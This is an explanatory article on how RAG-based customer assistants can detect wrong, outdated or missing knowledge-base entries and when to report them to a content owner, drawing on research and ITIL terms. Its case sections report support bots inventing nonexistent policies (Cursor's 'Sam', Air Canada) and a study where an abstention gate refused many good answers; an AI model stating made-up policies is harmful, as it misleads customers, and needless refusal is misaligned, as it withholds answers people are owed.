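# When an AI assistant should report a suspected fault in its knowledge base to a person

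## What is a fault in a knowledge base, and how does it differ from a wrong answer?

Many companies and public bodies use an AI assistant to answer questions from customers, citizens or their own staff. The assistant draws its answers from a knowledge base, a collection of documents, help articles or question-and-answer entries that people at the organisation have usually built up over several years. When an entry is wrong, everyone who asks about its subject can get the wrong answer. The assistant handles every question on that subject, so it may be well placed to notice signs of the error. This raises the questions of when the assistant should report the entry to a person, when it may correct the entry itself, and who is responsible for the result. The organisation has reason to care, since a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable in 2024 for a nonexistent refund policy that its chatbot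 described, according to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026).

Suppose an online shop has a help article that gives customers 30 days to return goods for a refund. The shop then shortens the window to 14 days, but nobody updates the article. About 400 people a month ask the assistant how long they have, and it tells them all 30 days. Customers who return their goods on day 10 never notice the error, but those who wait until day 20 get no refund.

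Each of the 400 replies is an answer error, a single wrong answer, whatever its cause. The article is a knowledge-base fault, which is a wrong, outdated, missing or contradictory entry that can cause many wrong answers. People easily confuse the two because users see only the answer.

### How an assistant answers from documents

Assistants of this kind commonly use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model first fetches relevant passages and then writes its answer from them. In *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025) built a RAG system to resemble those used in industry, and its design shows the usual steps.

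Before anyone asks a question, software cuts the documents into short passages, or chunks. An embedding model then turns each chunk into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. When a customer types "how long do I have to return these shoes?", the system converts the question in the same way and fetches the chunks whose numbers are closest. A second model compares those chunks with the question and reorders them by relevance. The system then sends the top few, along with the question, to a large language model, which writes the reply.

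No step in this sequence checks whether a passage is true. The search measures how well a passage matches the question, and an article with the old refund window matches a question about refunds as well as an article with the new one. A better model wouldn't help much, because a perfect search followed by a perfectly faithful reading would still give "30 days" to all 400 people every month.

### Three places where the answer can go wrong

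An answer can be wrong because the source is faulty, because the search misses the right source, or because the model misreads what it received or invents something. The customer can see the same words in all three cases. In each row below, the shop's true policy is 14 days, but the customer reads "30 days".

| Place of failure | What the refund article gives | What the search fetches | What repairs it |
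|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 30 days | The refund article | Someone rewrites the article |
| Search | 14 days | A page on exchanges, which allows 30 days | Engineers adjust the search |
| Model | 14 days | The refund article | Engineers change the model, its instructions or the checks on its output |

Only the top row describes a knowledge-base fault. If the assistant reports the article in either of the other two cases, someone will open the entry, find it correct, and learn nothing about the actual defect.

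Leung and colleagues list sixteen types of error, with real outputs from their system. Several show that a system can give a convincing wrong answer when its knowledge base is fine, as in the following three cases. When asked which of two defendants had received the longer prison sentence, the system named the one with four years. The documents recorded eight years for the other defendant, and the search had found that passage, but the reordering step ranked it too low to pass on. In another test, the system summarised a patient's medical history and included Parkinson's disease with tremors, although the records described a man in general good health before his symptoms began. A third answer correctly named the company that had cut its liabilities the most but gave the wrong amount, because the model had added two figures together.

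*Doctor-RAG* (2026), a system for diagnosing and repairing such failures, attributes each failure to the earliest component that makes it unrecoverable without intervention. It separates reasoning errors, where the model had enough evidence but reached the wrong conclusion, from retriever errors, where a sensible search failed to return the evidence. It also has a separate category for searches that were misdirected from the start, for instance because the model looked up the wrong name. The same rule can be extended to the documents. If the refund article is wrong, repairing the search or the model won't correct the answer, so the fault belongs to the article even if the model also garbled it.

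*FAIR-RAG* (2025), which tested a RAG system on trivia questions and questions that require several facts, traced 32.5% of the system's errors to retrieval and 31.0% to the model writing a flawed answer despite having the correct evidence. The remaining 36.5% came from the system's control logic. These shares depended heavily on the type of question. Retrieval accounted for 47% of errors on one trivia set, while reasoning accounted for a larger share on questions that require several facts. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), which drew on more than 150 papers on academic and industrial systems, attributed 40.9% of failures to retrieval and 30.9% to generation.

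These percentages describe how errors divide when the source is right. They don't measure how often a working help centre is wrong, so they aren't evidence that bad documents are rare. The three shares in *FAIR-RAG* add up to 100%, which leaves no share for wrong documents, and Leung and colleagues explicitly exclude "faults in the corpus" from their list. Leaving out wrong documents is reasonable for engineers who want to compare search methods, since a test needs an answer key and the documents supply it.

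### Four kinds of faulty entry

Since these error lists offer little help with the documents themselves, a simple division by what is wrong with the entry will do.

An outdated entry was true when somebody wrote it, but the facts have since changed. The refund article is the standard case. A careful reader who knew only the article would have no reason to doubt it.

When entries contradict each other, at most one of them can be right. Suppose the shop corrects the refund article to 14 days but forgets a page of Christmas shopping tips that still promises 30. The answer then depends on which passage the search fetches, so two customers who phrase the same question differently can get different deadlines. Even this half-finished correction is arguably an improvement, because the contradiction can be detected from the knowledge base alone, whereas the outdated article could not.

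A missing entry is a gap where users reasonably expect an answer. The shop's articles might cover refunds in general but not refunds for goods bought in a sale. A gap mainly does harm when the assistant doesn't admit that it has no answer. Leung and colleagues asked their system how much money a company had raised in December 2018. The passages it fetched covered that year but contained nothing about fundraising, and the system replied that the company had raised nothing. *The Deterministic Horizon* describes this combination of a coverage gap and a failure to abstain as a source of fabricated answers. It attributes 12.7% of failures to coverage gaps and reports a detection rate of only 8.3% for them.

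From outside, a missing entry looks the same as a failed search, since the model receives no useful passage in either case. Telling them apart requires looking through the knowledge base itself. The distinction matters for the report because the writer of help articles can fill a gap but cannot fix a search that misses an existing article.

The last kind is an entry that was false when it was written. Someone may have typed 41 for 14 or misunderstood the policy. Checking the entry's age doesn't help, because even an hour-old entry can be false.

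An entry can belong to more than one of these categories, but they are still worth separating because different evidence exposes each kind of fault, and a different person or document can settle it.

### Incidents and problems, handoffs and escalations

People who run computer systems for large organisations have long needed to separate one failure from the thing that keeps causing failures. Their field, IT service management, has standard words for it. The best-known body of guidance, ITIL, defines an incident as "an unplanned interruption to a service or reduction in the quality of a service", and a problem as "a cause, or potential cause, of one or more incidents", in the wording that EasyVista's *Incident Management* quotes from the ITIL 4 Foundation book. (The publishers planned to align the terminology of the detailed practice guides with ITIL Version 5 in the second half of 2026, according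 to ITSM.tools' *ITIL (Version 5) Explained*, so the exact wording may shift.)

A wrong answer and a fault in the knowledge base call for different work. IBM explains that incident management aims to restore service right away, while problem management addresses the underlying cause. A technician who restarts a crashed server has dealt with the incident, but if a faulty memory chip caused the crash, the server will crash again.

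In the shop, each customer who reads "30 days" is an incident, and the article is the problem. Suppose one of them is refused a refund on day 20 and complains to the assistant, which transfers the conversation to a member of staff. Transferring one user's conversation to a human is called a handoff. The member of staff apologises, perhaps makes an exception, and closes the case, but the article still gives 30 days. At 400 questions a month, about 13 more people will read it the next day.

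Escalation is a report of a suspected knowledge-base fault to the content owner, the named person or team with authority to decide what an entry should say. Call centres often use the word for passing a difficult customer up to a supervisor, but that is another handoff, because the supervisor receives a customer with a grievance rather than an entry and a reason to doubt it. An assistant can do one without the other. In the refund case it should probably do both, since the angry customer needs help today and the next 400 customers need a correct article.

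A good support team might spot the pattern from complaints and tell the content owner, but the complaints would come late. A customer who asks on the day of purchase cannot run into the true deadline before day 15, and by then nearly 200 other people have had the same answer. The complaints may also go to different members of staff, each of whom sees only one confused customer.

ITIL's phrase "potential cause" also matters here, because it includes faults that have not yet caused an incident. VCCS's *TDX*, a help page of Virginia's community colleges, gives the example of a server that is used only in office hours and crashes in the evening. Strictly, there is no incident yet, because nobody has lost any service. In the same way, the refund article becomes a problem as soon as the policy changes, even if no customer asks until the following week. An assistant that can detect the fault without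 relying on complaints, for example by comparing the article with a newer document, could report it before it misleads anyone.

Between the report and the repair, the entry is what service managers call a known error, which Emory University's *IT Service Management Glossary* defines as a problem with a documented root cause and a workaround. For the shop, the root cause is the missed policy change, and a workaround might be to send every refund question to staff until someone rewrites the article. These handoffs are a decent temporary fix, but a poor one if they go on for months because nobody has told the content owner.

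A problem in ITIL's sense can lie outside the documents. For example, a search may persistently rank the wrong page first, or a model may keep inventing the same rule. A run of identical wrong answers shows that there is an underlying cause, but that cause may not be an article in the knowledge base.

### Olive and Sam

Two assistants that made the news for strange replies show how hard it is to locate a fault from the answers alone.

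In February 2026, customers of the Australian supermarket chain Woolworths described odd phone calls with its AI assistant, Olive. When one caller gave a date of birth, Olive rambled about its mother being born in the same year, according to an AFP report in The Star, *Australian supermarket giant reins in AI assistant claiming to be human* (2026). Another caller said Olive mentioned an uncle who "was one of the 1st ever fuel cells". These remarks looked like hallucinations, the usual term for things a language model makes up, and the AFP report ended by warning that AI agents can hallucinate.

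Woolworths gave a more ordinary explanation. Mediaweek's *Woolworths reins in AI helper 'Olive' after unhinged 'mother' chats* includes a spokesperson's statement that a team member had written some responses about birthdays several years earlier to help Olive connect with customers, and that the company had recently removed them after customer feedback. The Sizzle reports that Woolworths told the news site Crikey that Olive, which dates from 2018, still used pre-programmed scripts for some responses. An analysis from The Conversation, carried by Mint, suggests that a caller probably entered something that looked like a birthdate, and an old decision tree returned the matching "fun fact".

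If that is right, Olive's software correctly found and delivered the stored line for the situation, and the fault was in the line itself. This was not strictly RAG, since a rule rather than a search seems to have selected the text, but a RAG system can fail in the same way. The lines about relatives were never true, so they belong with the false entries, although somebody wrote them on purpose and the company evidently once thought them charming. Checking them against other documents would not have settled whether to keep them, so a person with authority over Olive's script had to decide.

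The explanation relies on the company's word and may not cover everything. One user relayed a parent's account of Olive claiming to be a real person and recalling its mother's "angry voice". This account is second-hand, but it describes more than a birthday remark. The Conversation's analysis also reports wrong prices for basic items and suggests they may come from a weak connection between the language model and current price data. Deleting the birthday script would not correct those prices.

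The Cursor case, from April 2025, was the opposite. Cursor is an AI coding tool made by Anysphere. Some users were logged out when they switched between devices, and wrote to support. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) recounts that a bot signing as "Sam" told them the logouts were "expected behavior" under a new login policy. The supposed policy barred customers from using Cursor on more than one machine, and reports of cancelled subscriptions followed.

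In this case, the company's own account suggests that the error came from the model. "We have no such policy", the co-founder Michael Truell wrote in a Reddit comment quoted by eWeek, and he called the reply an incorrect response from a front-line support bot. He later attributed the logouts to a security update. Several customers were told about the invented rule, according to the New York Times excerpt in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1039*. It must have looked like a written policy to those customers as they compared replies online.

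Anysphere has not said publicly which documents the bot had, so a stray page could have led to the answer, though this is unlikely. It is more likely that the knowledge base had a gap. If no entry explained that a security update could log people out, the model had nothing to base a correct answer on. Asking the content owner to correct the one-device policy would have achieved nothing, because there was no such entry to correct. A report that customers kept asking about logouts, and that the knowledge base didn't cover them, could have led someone to write the missing article and perhaps to look at the update as well.

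## How can an assistant tell that its source is wrong?

An assistant can't tell from the shop's refund article alone that the article is outdated. It has to compare the article with something else, such as another entry, a newer policy file, a reply that a staff member wrote by hand, a run of complaints, or the general knowledge that the language model picked up in training.

A mismatch in any of these comparisons is a reason to suspect the article, but some mismatches are much stronger evidence than others. A wrong answer can also come from the search or the model, so the assistant needs a way to rule those out before it reports the article to the content owner.

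### Entries that contradict each other

An assistant can detect a contradiction, such as 14 days on one page and 30 on another, using only the knowledge base, but ordinary RAG systems don't look for one. In an example from *ConflictRAG* (2026), a question about vitamin D retrieves an older guideline of 400 international units and a newer one of 600–800. A conventional system passes both to the model, which may mix them in its reply without warning the reader.

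Comparing the passages retrieved for one question would catch some of these conflicts. But the shop's page of Christmas shopping tips may rank too low to be retrieved with the refund article for most refund questions. To find the page, the assistant has to take a statement from the article and search the whole knowledge base for anything that conflicts with it.

Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, built a system at Stanford that does this for Wikipedia. They call it CLAIRE. It works on atomic facts, which are short statements that each carry one piece of information and make sense on their own. For a fact f from a collection of documents C, their definition of an inconsistency is:

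CLID(C, f) = True if there is some E ⊆ C for which NLI(E, f) = Refutes; otherwise False.

CLID stands for corpus-level inconsistency detection. NLI is natural language inference, a standard task of deciding whether some evidence supports a statement, refutes it, or gives too little information to tell. E is any set of documents from the collection. It can contain several documents because some contradictions appear only when a reader combines them. For example, one Wikipedia article dated the first decipherable Egyptian sentence to the 28th century BC. A second article traced the sentence to a seal impression from a particular tomb, and a third dated that impression to about 2690 BC, which is in the 27th century.

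Strictly, an assistant would have to check the whole collection before calling a fact consistent, because a single passage that refutes the fact makes it inconsistent. Fact-checking software can usually do less, since it is built on the assumption that the documents agree with each other and can stop at the first passage that settles the claim.

To check a fact, CLAIRE writes a search query, reads 15 passages, looks for any that conflict with the fact, and uses what it finds to write the next query. It has ten steps in all, and can use a step to work out whether two similar names belong to the same person or to get a short explanation of an unfamiliar term, such as the tie-break rules in tennis. At the end, it scores how likely the fact is to be inconsistent, from 0 to 1, and shows a human reader the evidence.

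Semnani and colleagues at Stanford ran CLAIRE on 700 facts drawn at random from the English Wikipedia of 1 November 2024 to estimate how common contradictions are. CLAIRE flagged 44 facts, and people who checked the flags confirmed 23, or 3.3% of the sample (±1.7 percentage points at 99% confidence). The researchers treat this as a lower bound, since CLAIRE may have missed contradictions among the other 656 facts. The figure doesn't carry over to a company's help centre, which has different writers and far fewer pages. It also counts only facts that conflict with something else in Wikipedia, so it isn't an estimate of how many facts are false.

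The other 21 flags were not confirmed, so almost half of CLAIRE's reports on ordinary text would have wasted somebody's time. CLAIRE confused people who shared a name, compared figures from different years, and treated rounding as disagreement. In one case, one article put the 1904 New York subway fare at $2 in 2023 money and another put it at $1.70, but neither figure is really wrong. A help centre has many cases that could cause the same kinds of mistakes, such as two products with similar names or a price given with and without tax.

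### How good are the detectors?

With CLAIRE's help, the same group also built a test set of 955 Wikipedia facts, 34.7% of which people had judged to be inconsistent. CLAIRE was the best automated system on the test half, with an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 75.1%. This is the chance that a randomly chosen inconsistent fact gets a higher score than a randomly chosen consistent one. CLAIRE therefore put about one such pair in four in the wrong order, while random guessing would get half wrong.

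CLAIRE's accuracy was 69.3%, only about 10 percentage points above the 59% that a program would have scored by calling every fact consistent. But the test was deliberately hard. The researchers started with 89,300 facts and used a quick automated check to keep only 1,880 that looked as if something might contradict them, which removed most of the easy cases.

A detector that does reasonably well on a test with equal numbers of faulty and sound entries can still produce mostly false alarms in use, because most entries are sound. *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs* (2026) tested GPT-4o on contradictions within single documents. Depending on the method, the model caught between 67% and 79% of the contradictory documents and wrongly flagged between 14% and 40% of the others. Suppose a help centre has 1,000 articles and 33 of them contain a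 contradiction. The method with the fewest false alarms would correctly flag about 22 articles and wrongly flag about 139, so a reviewer would open roughly six sound articles for every faulty one.

CLAIRE's results with people are more encouraging. Eight experienced Wikipedia editors each spent 30 minutes looking for inconsistencies in one article with CLAIRE, which ran as a browser extension and highlighted doubtful claims, and 30 minutes on a different article without it. Without CLAIRE, they could use any other tool, including search engines and chatbots. They found 64.7% more inconsistencies per hour with CLAIRE, and seven of the eight reported more confidence in spotting them. The study was small, though, and the researchers had chosen articles they already knew contained several contradictions, so the editors had little chance to find out how much time they would lose to false flags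 on an article without inconsistencies.

All of these tests used models that are now old. The GPT-4o version behind CLAIRE's best results dates from November 2024, and nobody seems to have published a rerun of the benchmark with the much stronger models of 2026, so the 75.1% is best read as a record of what systems could do in 2025. Newer models will not necessarily do better. When Semnani and colleagues ran CLAIRE with o3-mini, a model trained to reason at length, using the same prompt, its AUROC on the validation half was 68.1%, compared with 80.9% for GPT-4o. o3-mini's scores clustered near 0 and 1, so they were little use for deciding which flags to look at first.

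The closest 2026 evidence comes from a different kind of audit. *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?* (2026) describes an agent that searched a huge collection of Slovak web pages for defects such as content farms and Czech pages labelled as Slovak. In an additional run with Claude Opus 5, the agent recorded eight findings, against seven primary findings from the main runs, at 2.9 to 3.7 times the cost of a main run. It identified exactly the same 1,408,437 documents as one large content farm. But the blinded human check didn't include this run's findings, so it's unclear whether the stronger model was more accurate or only recorded more findings. The defects also weren't contradictions between statements, which are harder to recognise than a content farm.

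Running a ten-step search on every statement in a large knowledge base would be expensive. Checking a sample would cost less. *Retrieval as Reasoning* (2026) describes a wiki that a language model builds from source documents. Software compares samples of related pages and records conflicting dates, attributes and relations in an "Error Book". A shop could do something similar by comparing only the pages that mention refunds. This would miss conflicts outside the sample, but checking the right pages occasionally is probably more useful than a full audit that the shop can't afford to repeat.

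### What a contradiction leaves open

A contradiction shows that at least one entry is wrong, but not which one. Wikipedia's article on the architect Oscar Niemeyer gave Lúcio Costa's age in 1936 as 29, while Costa's own article said he was born in February 1902, which would make him 34. Under the definition above, the birth date is just as inconsistent as the age, because each contradicts the other. Similarly, in the shop, a detector that finds 14 days on one page and 30 on another will flag both pages, even if somebody has just corrected one of them.

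When two pages contradict each other, it is reasonable to guess that the newer one is right, but it can be wrong too. For example, the writer of this year's Christmas tips may have copied the refund window from last year's. An assistant that reports a contradiction should therefore send the content owner both passages with their dates, without presenting the older one as the error.

Sometimes two entries disagree and neither is wrong. Wei, Ehrhart and Troncy (2026) compared answers from Wikipedia's tables with answers from Wikidata, a free database of facts, in *Detecting Knowledge Inconsistencies Across Text, Tables, and Knowledge Graphs*. They found that many mismatches were differences of detail or date. For the season finale of the television series *Designated Survivor*, a table gave 16 May 2018 and Wikidata gave 7 June 2019. The first date was right when the series seemed to have ended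 after two seasons, and the second became right after a third. Conflicting measurements can also both be right. Dakar's elevation was 22 metres in one source and 10 in the other, possibly because the two figures came from different points in the city. Similarly, a help centre might give one refund window for shop purchases and another for online ones, and the only fault would be a missing heading.

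The more serious limit is that this kind of search cannot find a false entry that nothing contradicts. If the refund article is the only page that mentions the deadline, or if ten other pages have copied the 30 days from it, CLAIRE would not flag it. An editor trying to make the pages consistent can also remove the only visible sign of the fault by changing the correct pages to match the wrong figure.

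### Files that change or grow old

A better clue that an article is outdated is a change in its source material. Software can detect a changed file with very little computation. The Protein Data Bank, an archive of three-dimensional structures of biological molecules, runs an AI help desk for the scientists who submit structures. *RCSB PDB AI Help Desk* (Chithari, Young and colleagues, 2026) describes how the help desk keeps its knowledge base current.

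The system runs each source file through SHA-256, a formula that turns any file into a short string of characters called a hash. Changing a single letter in the file produces a completely different hash. The system stores the hashes and compares them with new ones to find added, altered or deleted files. If anything has changed, it rebuilds the whole search index in a separate table and swaps that table in, so the help desk stays open during the rebuild. An optional link to shared folders can bring in updated documents every 15 minutes.

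Checking document hashes prevents one fault, in which someone corrects a document but the assistant keeps answering from the old copy. A new hash doesn't show whether the edit was right, since a typing error changes the hash just as a correction does. A document can also become wrong while its hash stays the same, for example when a web page it links to disappears. Chithari and colleagues report that internal testing found source documents with outdated information, such as dead web addresses.

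Hashes are more useful when the organisation also records which articles depend on which files. If the shop's legal department saves a new refund policy, the assistant can then look up and check every article that relies on the old one. Amazon has tried a version of this for software. *Mind the Gap* (Masoero, 2026) describes a group of AI agents that maintain the documentation of an internal service for A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product. One agent watches for code changes, looks up the affected documents in a register, and flags those that may no longer match the code.

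Over the 43 days of the trial, that agent recorded no gaps. The documentation may have been in good order, but the result doesn't establish that. Masoero points out that the agent acts only when someone merges new code, and only on code that the register links to a document. The hard part of this method is usually keeping the register complete, and if a link is missing, the agent reports nothing about that code.

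Where there is no record of what an article depends on, its age is a rough substitute, but how much age matters depends on the kind of fact. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) reports an audit of lesser-known facts from Wikidata in which about 75% of the entries for company headquarters were stale. For example, Roku was still listed in Los Gatos, although it had moved to San Jose in 2019. A company's founding year, by contrast, doesn't change. A single rule such as "review everything after twelve months" would therefore send the content owner many articles that are still correct, such as instructions for descaling a kettle, and would miss a refund article written last month, even if the policy had since changed.

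### Replies from staff

Staff who answer customers by hand often know things that the knowledge base doesn't contain. If the assistant drafts an answer to each question and compares it with the reply a staff member sends, a difference may point to a fault in the knowledge base.

In one case handled by Amazon's system, a user reported that a long analysis job had vanished from the service's website. The agent read the documentation and suggested that an automated process might have replaced the job, or that the default view might be hiding it. The engineer on duty explained the actual cause: a scheduled update had restarted the machine halfway through the job, and the restarted job had then hit a time limit. No document mentioned the limit. A second agent compared the two replies, identified the missing fact and added it to a list of gaps. During the trial, the system processed 499 requests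 and found 92 gaps across all its detection methods.

This signal takes no extra work from the staff, but it covers fewer statements than one might expect. A panel of three language models compared 1,121 statements in the agent's replies with what the engineers had written. The engineers' replies supported 245 of the statements, contradicted 57, and did not address 813. People who answer support requests tend to stick to what the customer asked, so when they don't contradict an article, that is very weak evidence that the article is right.

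A contradiction doesn't prove that the article is wrong either, because staff have access to information that an assistant doesn't. Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, studied the support staff of a company's referral programme. Their checking agent, Walker, broke 2,760 staff replies into 8,680 factual claims and looked for each one in the knowledge base and the available customer records. It verified 74.8% of them. About half of the unresolved claims concerned missing or incomplete customer records, which a writer of help articles couldn't have fixed. Walker sorts unresolved claims into gaps in knowledge, customer data and the rules for serving customers, for editors and developers to review.

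In the refund case, a member of staff may kindly grant a refund to a customer who complains on day 20, even though the article correctly gives a 14-day window. An assistant that compares the reply with the article might wrongly conclude that the real window is longer. One exception shouldn't count for much, but ten staff members who all apply the same unwritten rule probably should. The content owner then has to decide whether to correct the article or the staff.

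Some systems ask staff directly. In *Agent-in-the-Loop* (2025), support staff flag missing policies and unwritten practices while helping a customer. This takes some of their time, but a person who flags a missing policy has already ruled out that the departure from the knowledge base was a one-off favour. *Vigil*, the system in *Help Without Being Asked* (2026), instead keeps, deletes or updates the entry without asking staff, based on a comparison with the later conversation.

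### Complaints that gather on one entry

Several complaints about answers drawn from the same article are stronger evidence that the article is wrong than the same number spread across the whole help centre. The assistant can see this pattern only if it records which articles it used for each answer. Chithari and colleagues describe the feedback records of the Protein Data Bank's help desk as containing the question, the start of the answer, a star rating and the number of documents cited. That number is not enough, because grouping complaints by document requires the documents' names.

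Customers and staff can't be relied on to name the right article either. *AvalancheBench* (2026) tests how well an AI system reviews an invented software company's knowledge base by reading its support requests. The requests refer to documents by phrases such as "the old SMS recovery article", and 16% of the time these phrases refer to the wrong document. In the simulation, front-line staff pass 48% of requests up to engineers when the documentation for a problem is missing, against 8% when it is partly there. The designers chose these numbers, so they aren't measurements of real help desks, but they illustrate why it is sensible to look for subjects where requests keep reaching the most expensive staff.

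Customers also complain about correct articles when they dislike the policy. If a shop corrects its refund article from 30 days to 14, it may well get more complaints than it did before. A customer who thinks 14 days is ungenerous has given no reason to doubt the text. The useful complaints describe a conflict between the assistant's answer and what happened next, such as "your assistant told me 30 days and the shop refused on day 20".

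Some errors never produce complaints. Suppose the article gave customers 7 days to return an item when the policy was 14. A customer who wanted to return shoes on day 10 would read the answer, conclude that it was too late, and keep them, without knowing there was anything to complain about. The shop may not learn of an error like this, though it would probably find out some other way about one that cost the shop money.

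### The model's own training

A language model is trained on a great deal of public text, and what it learned may conflict with the passage in front of it. *ConflictRAG* separates this kind of conflict from a conflict between two documents. When the passage concerns public facts, a conflict with training can be a useful clue that the passage is wrong. For example, a model trained on many recent health guidelines has some basis for doubting a leaflet that still recommends an old dose of vitamin D.

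A model's training is a weak check on a company's private policies. The training data probably included nothing about this shop's refund window, so the model can only compare the article with what shops usually offer. If the outdated article gives 30 days and that is common elsewhere, the model may accept it and flag the corrected one. The check is even less reliable if the training data included an old copy of the shop's website, because the model would then compare the corrected article with the outdated figure.

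The value of a model's disagreement as evidence of a fault depends on how much more often the model disagrees with wrong entries than with correct ones. Suppose that one entry in twenty is wrong, and that the model disagrees with 60% of the wrong entries and 50% of the correct ones. Out of 1,000 entries, it would disagree with 30 wrong ones and 475 correct ones, so a disagreement would raise the probability of a fault only from 5% to about 6%. If the model disagreed with just 5% of the correct entries, as it might for well-documented public facts, a disagreement would raise the probability to about 39%. These rates are invented, but a company could measure its own by testing the model on a few hundred entries that people have already checked.

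### Is it the source or the search?

A simple way to check whether the article caused a doubtful answer is to ask the question again and supply the right article directly, without a search. In the shop, the true refund window is 14 days, but a customer has read "30 days". If the article gives 14 days and the new answer does too, the fault was in the original search, which failed to deliver the article. If the article gives 14 days but the model still answers "30 days", the model is at fault. If the article itself gives 30 days and the model repeats it, the article needs correcting.

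The test doesn't show what the true policy is. Someone must already know it or have good evidence for it from one of the signals above.

It also matters that the article replaces the original passages instead of being added to them. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) found that answers were best with a moderate number of passages and got worse when the search fetched more, even though the right passage was then more likely to be among them. The same paper separates failed searches from "packing" failures, in which the search finds the right passage but the system leaves it out of the text it gives the model. Someone who looked only at the search results would wrongly blame the model for these failures. *RAGExplorer* (2026), a tool for diagnosing RAG systems, attributes an error to the model overlooking evidence only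 if the final text contained all the evidence the question required.

Stoianov and colleagues ran this kind of test on 207 conversations that depended on their knowledge base. Their judge classed 8.3% of the agent's answers as containing hallucinations when the agent used the ordinary search, and 8.2% when it was given the correct passages. Failed searches therefore explained almost none of the remaining errors in that system. The result is less informative about faulty documents, because the judge looked for statements that the agent's evidence didn't support and for breaches of the company's response rules, so an answer copied faithfully from a wrong article could pass.

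Masoero reversed the test by changing only the documents. After people had approved corrections to the documentation, the agent answered 35 of the earlier requests again with the same model and instructions. Blinded judges preferred the new answer in 71.4% of cases, and a blinded human audit of the same pairs gave 74.3%. This is decent evidence that gaps in the documents had made the earlier answers worse, although the sample was small and included only requests where the agent had not been highly confident in its first answer.

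Replaying a question is harder when the assistant searches in several rounds. It might first look up which product a customer bought and then search for that product's refund terms. Correcting a wrong result in the first round changes the second search and everything that follows. *When Failures Propagate* (2026) warns that reading the record of such a search is not enough to establish which step caused the wrong answer.

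### A contradiction that the search never fetched

*HoMe* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) offers a similar rule for assistants that use stored notes and transcripts of past conversations as their knowledge base. HoMe is a system of AI agents that diagnose wrong answers and then rewrite the assistant's software. For each wrong answer, an agent checks the text that the search returned. If that text contained the necessary information, the fault lies in the answering. If only the store contained it, the fault lies in the search. If neither did, the assistant either never wrote the information down or later lost it, and the agent checks saved versions of the store to find out which.

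In one test, a user mentioned starting *Elbow Room*, a book by the philosopher Daniel Dennett, on 13 March. Five lines further down in the same stored conversation, the user said they had never read any of Dennett's books. When the assistant was asked whether the user had read Dennett, its search returned only the first statement, so it had no way to notice the contradiction. In another conversation, the search returned both sides of a contradiction, and the model answered only "Yes". A report to a content owner would be justified in both cases, but the first assistant also needs a better search, and the second needs better instructions for handling conflicts.

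HoMe's agents tried to solve such problems with an auditor, an extra call to a language model that compared each draft answer with the evidence. If the auditor judged that the evidence lacked the requested detail, an abstention gate replaced the draft with a refusal to answer. If it found a conflict, the gate could present both statements instead.

The average score on 200 questions fell from 0.612 to 0.476. The gate replaced the draft answer with a refusal on 72 questions, and the average score on those fell from 0.586 to 0.101, since many of the rejected drafts had been good. The auditor read at most 3,000 characters from any file and 12,000 in total, and these limits cut off some of the evidence in 54 of the 72 cases. The auditor also couldn't distinguish a missing detail from an answer that required combining several records. It overrode 18 of the 20 answers about the order of events.

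An assistant that looks for missing entries could easily make the same mistake, since "I can't find it in these passages" is a much weaker claim than "it isn't in the knowledge base". HoMe's agents removed the refusals and let the auditor present a conflict only if it was at least 75% confident, no later statement had replaced the earlier one, and the draft had already acknowledged a disagreement. The score rose to 0.676, above the original 0.612, though part of the gain may have come from the assistant rebuilding its stored notes before this last test. Scores rose from 0.456 to 0.625 on questions about contradictions, but fell from 0.750 to 0.625 on questions about facts that had changed over time, which are the closest match to the refund article.

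## When should a suspected fault go to a person?

Comparing an entry with other documents, staff replies or complaints usually gives only a probability that the entry is wrong. The organisation therefore has to choose how high that probability must be before the assistant reports the entry to the content owner. A false alarm wastes somebody's time, but if the assistant doesn't report an entry that is wrong, people keep getting wrong answers.

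### Weighing a review against a mistake

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, worked out this trade-off for a single decision, in which a language model has made a prediction and can either act on it or ask a person. They call asking a person "escalating", although in their setting it settles only one case and doesn't repair any document.

Asking always costs the same amount, the cost of a review. Acting costs nothing if the prediction is right, and the cost of an error if it is wrong. If p is the chance that the prediction is right, acting costs (1 − p) × cost of error on average. Asking is therefore cheaper when

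cost of review < (1 − p) × cost of error,

which is the same as

p < 1 − (cost of review ÷ cost of error).

Suppose an error costs $40 and a review costs $10. A review is then worth paying for if the assistant's chance of being right is below 1 − 10/40, or 75%. At 70%, acting without a review loses $12 on average, which is more than the review costs, but at 80% it loses only $8. The escalation threshold, the probability of error above which reporting costs less than carrying on, is therefore 25%.

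DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that no cut-off gives a lower average cost than 75%, as long as the model's probabilities are accurate. This follows because the two options have the same average cost at exactly 75%, and a different option has the lower cost on each side.

Qian (2026), in *Removable Defects*, traces the rule to the "reject option" that Chow described in 1957 and 1970, under which a classifier may decline to classify an uncertain case. According to *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023), if an error carries a loss of 1 and a rejection carries a loss of c, the classifier should decline when its most likely answer has a probability of 1 − c or less. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) gives a more general version, in which the classifier declines whenever the expected loss from answering is at least the loss from declining. This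 version is more useful for a knowledge base because the expected loss can include more than one wrong answer.

A later line of research, called learning to defer, trains the system together with its rule for passing cases to an expert. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) extends the theory to several experts. A company has a similar problem if its legal department owns the refund policy and its warehouse owns the delivery times, since a report only helps if it reaches the right owner. But the paper is mainly mathematical and leaves extensive tests on experts with overlapping fields for later.

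The person who gets the question can also be wrong. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, studied AI agents that pass a task to a stronger model partway through, and included the helper's reliability in the formula. If the helper is right with probability q, the agent should ask when its own chance of success falls below

q − (cost of asking ÷ cost of error).

With a perfect helper, q is 1 and the formula reduces to the one above. If asking is 15% as bad as an error, a helper who is right only 90% of the time lowers the cut-off from 85% to 75%.

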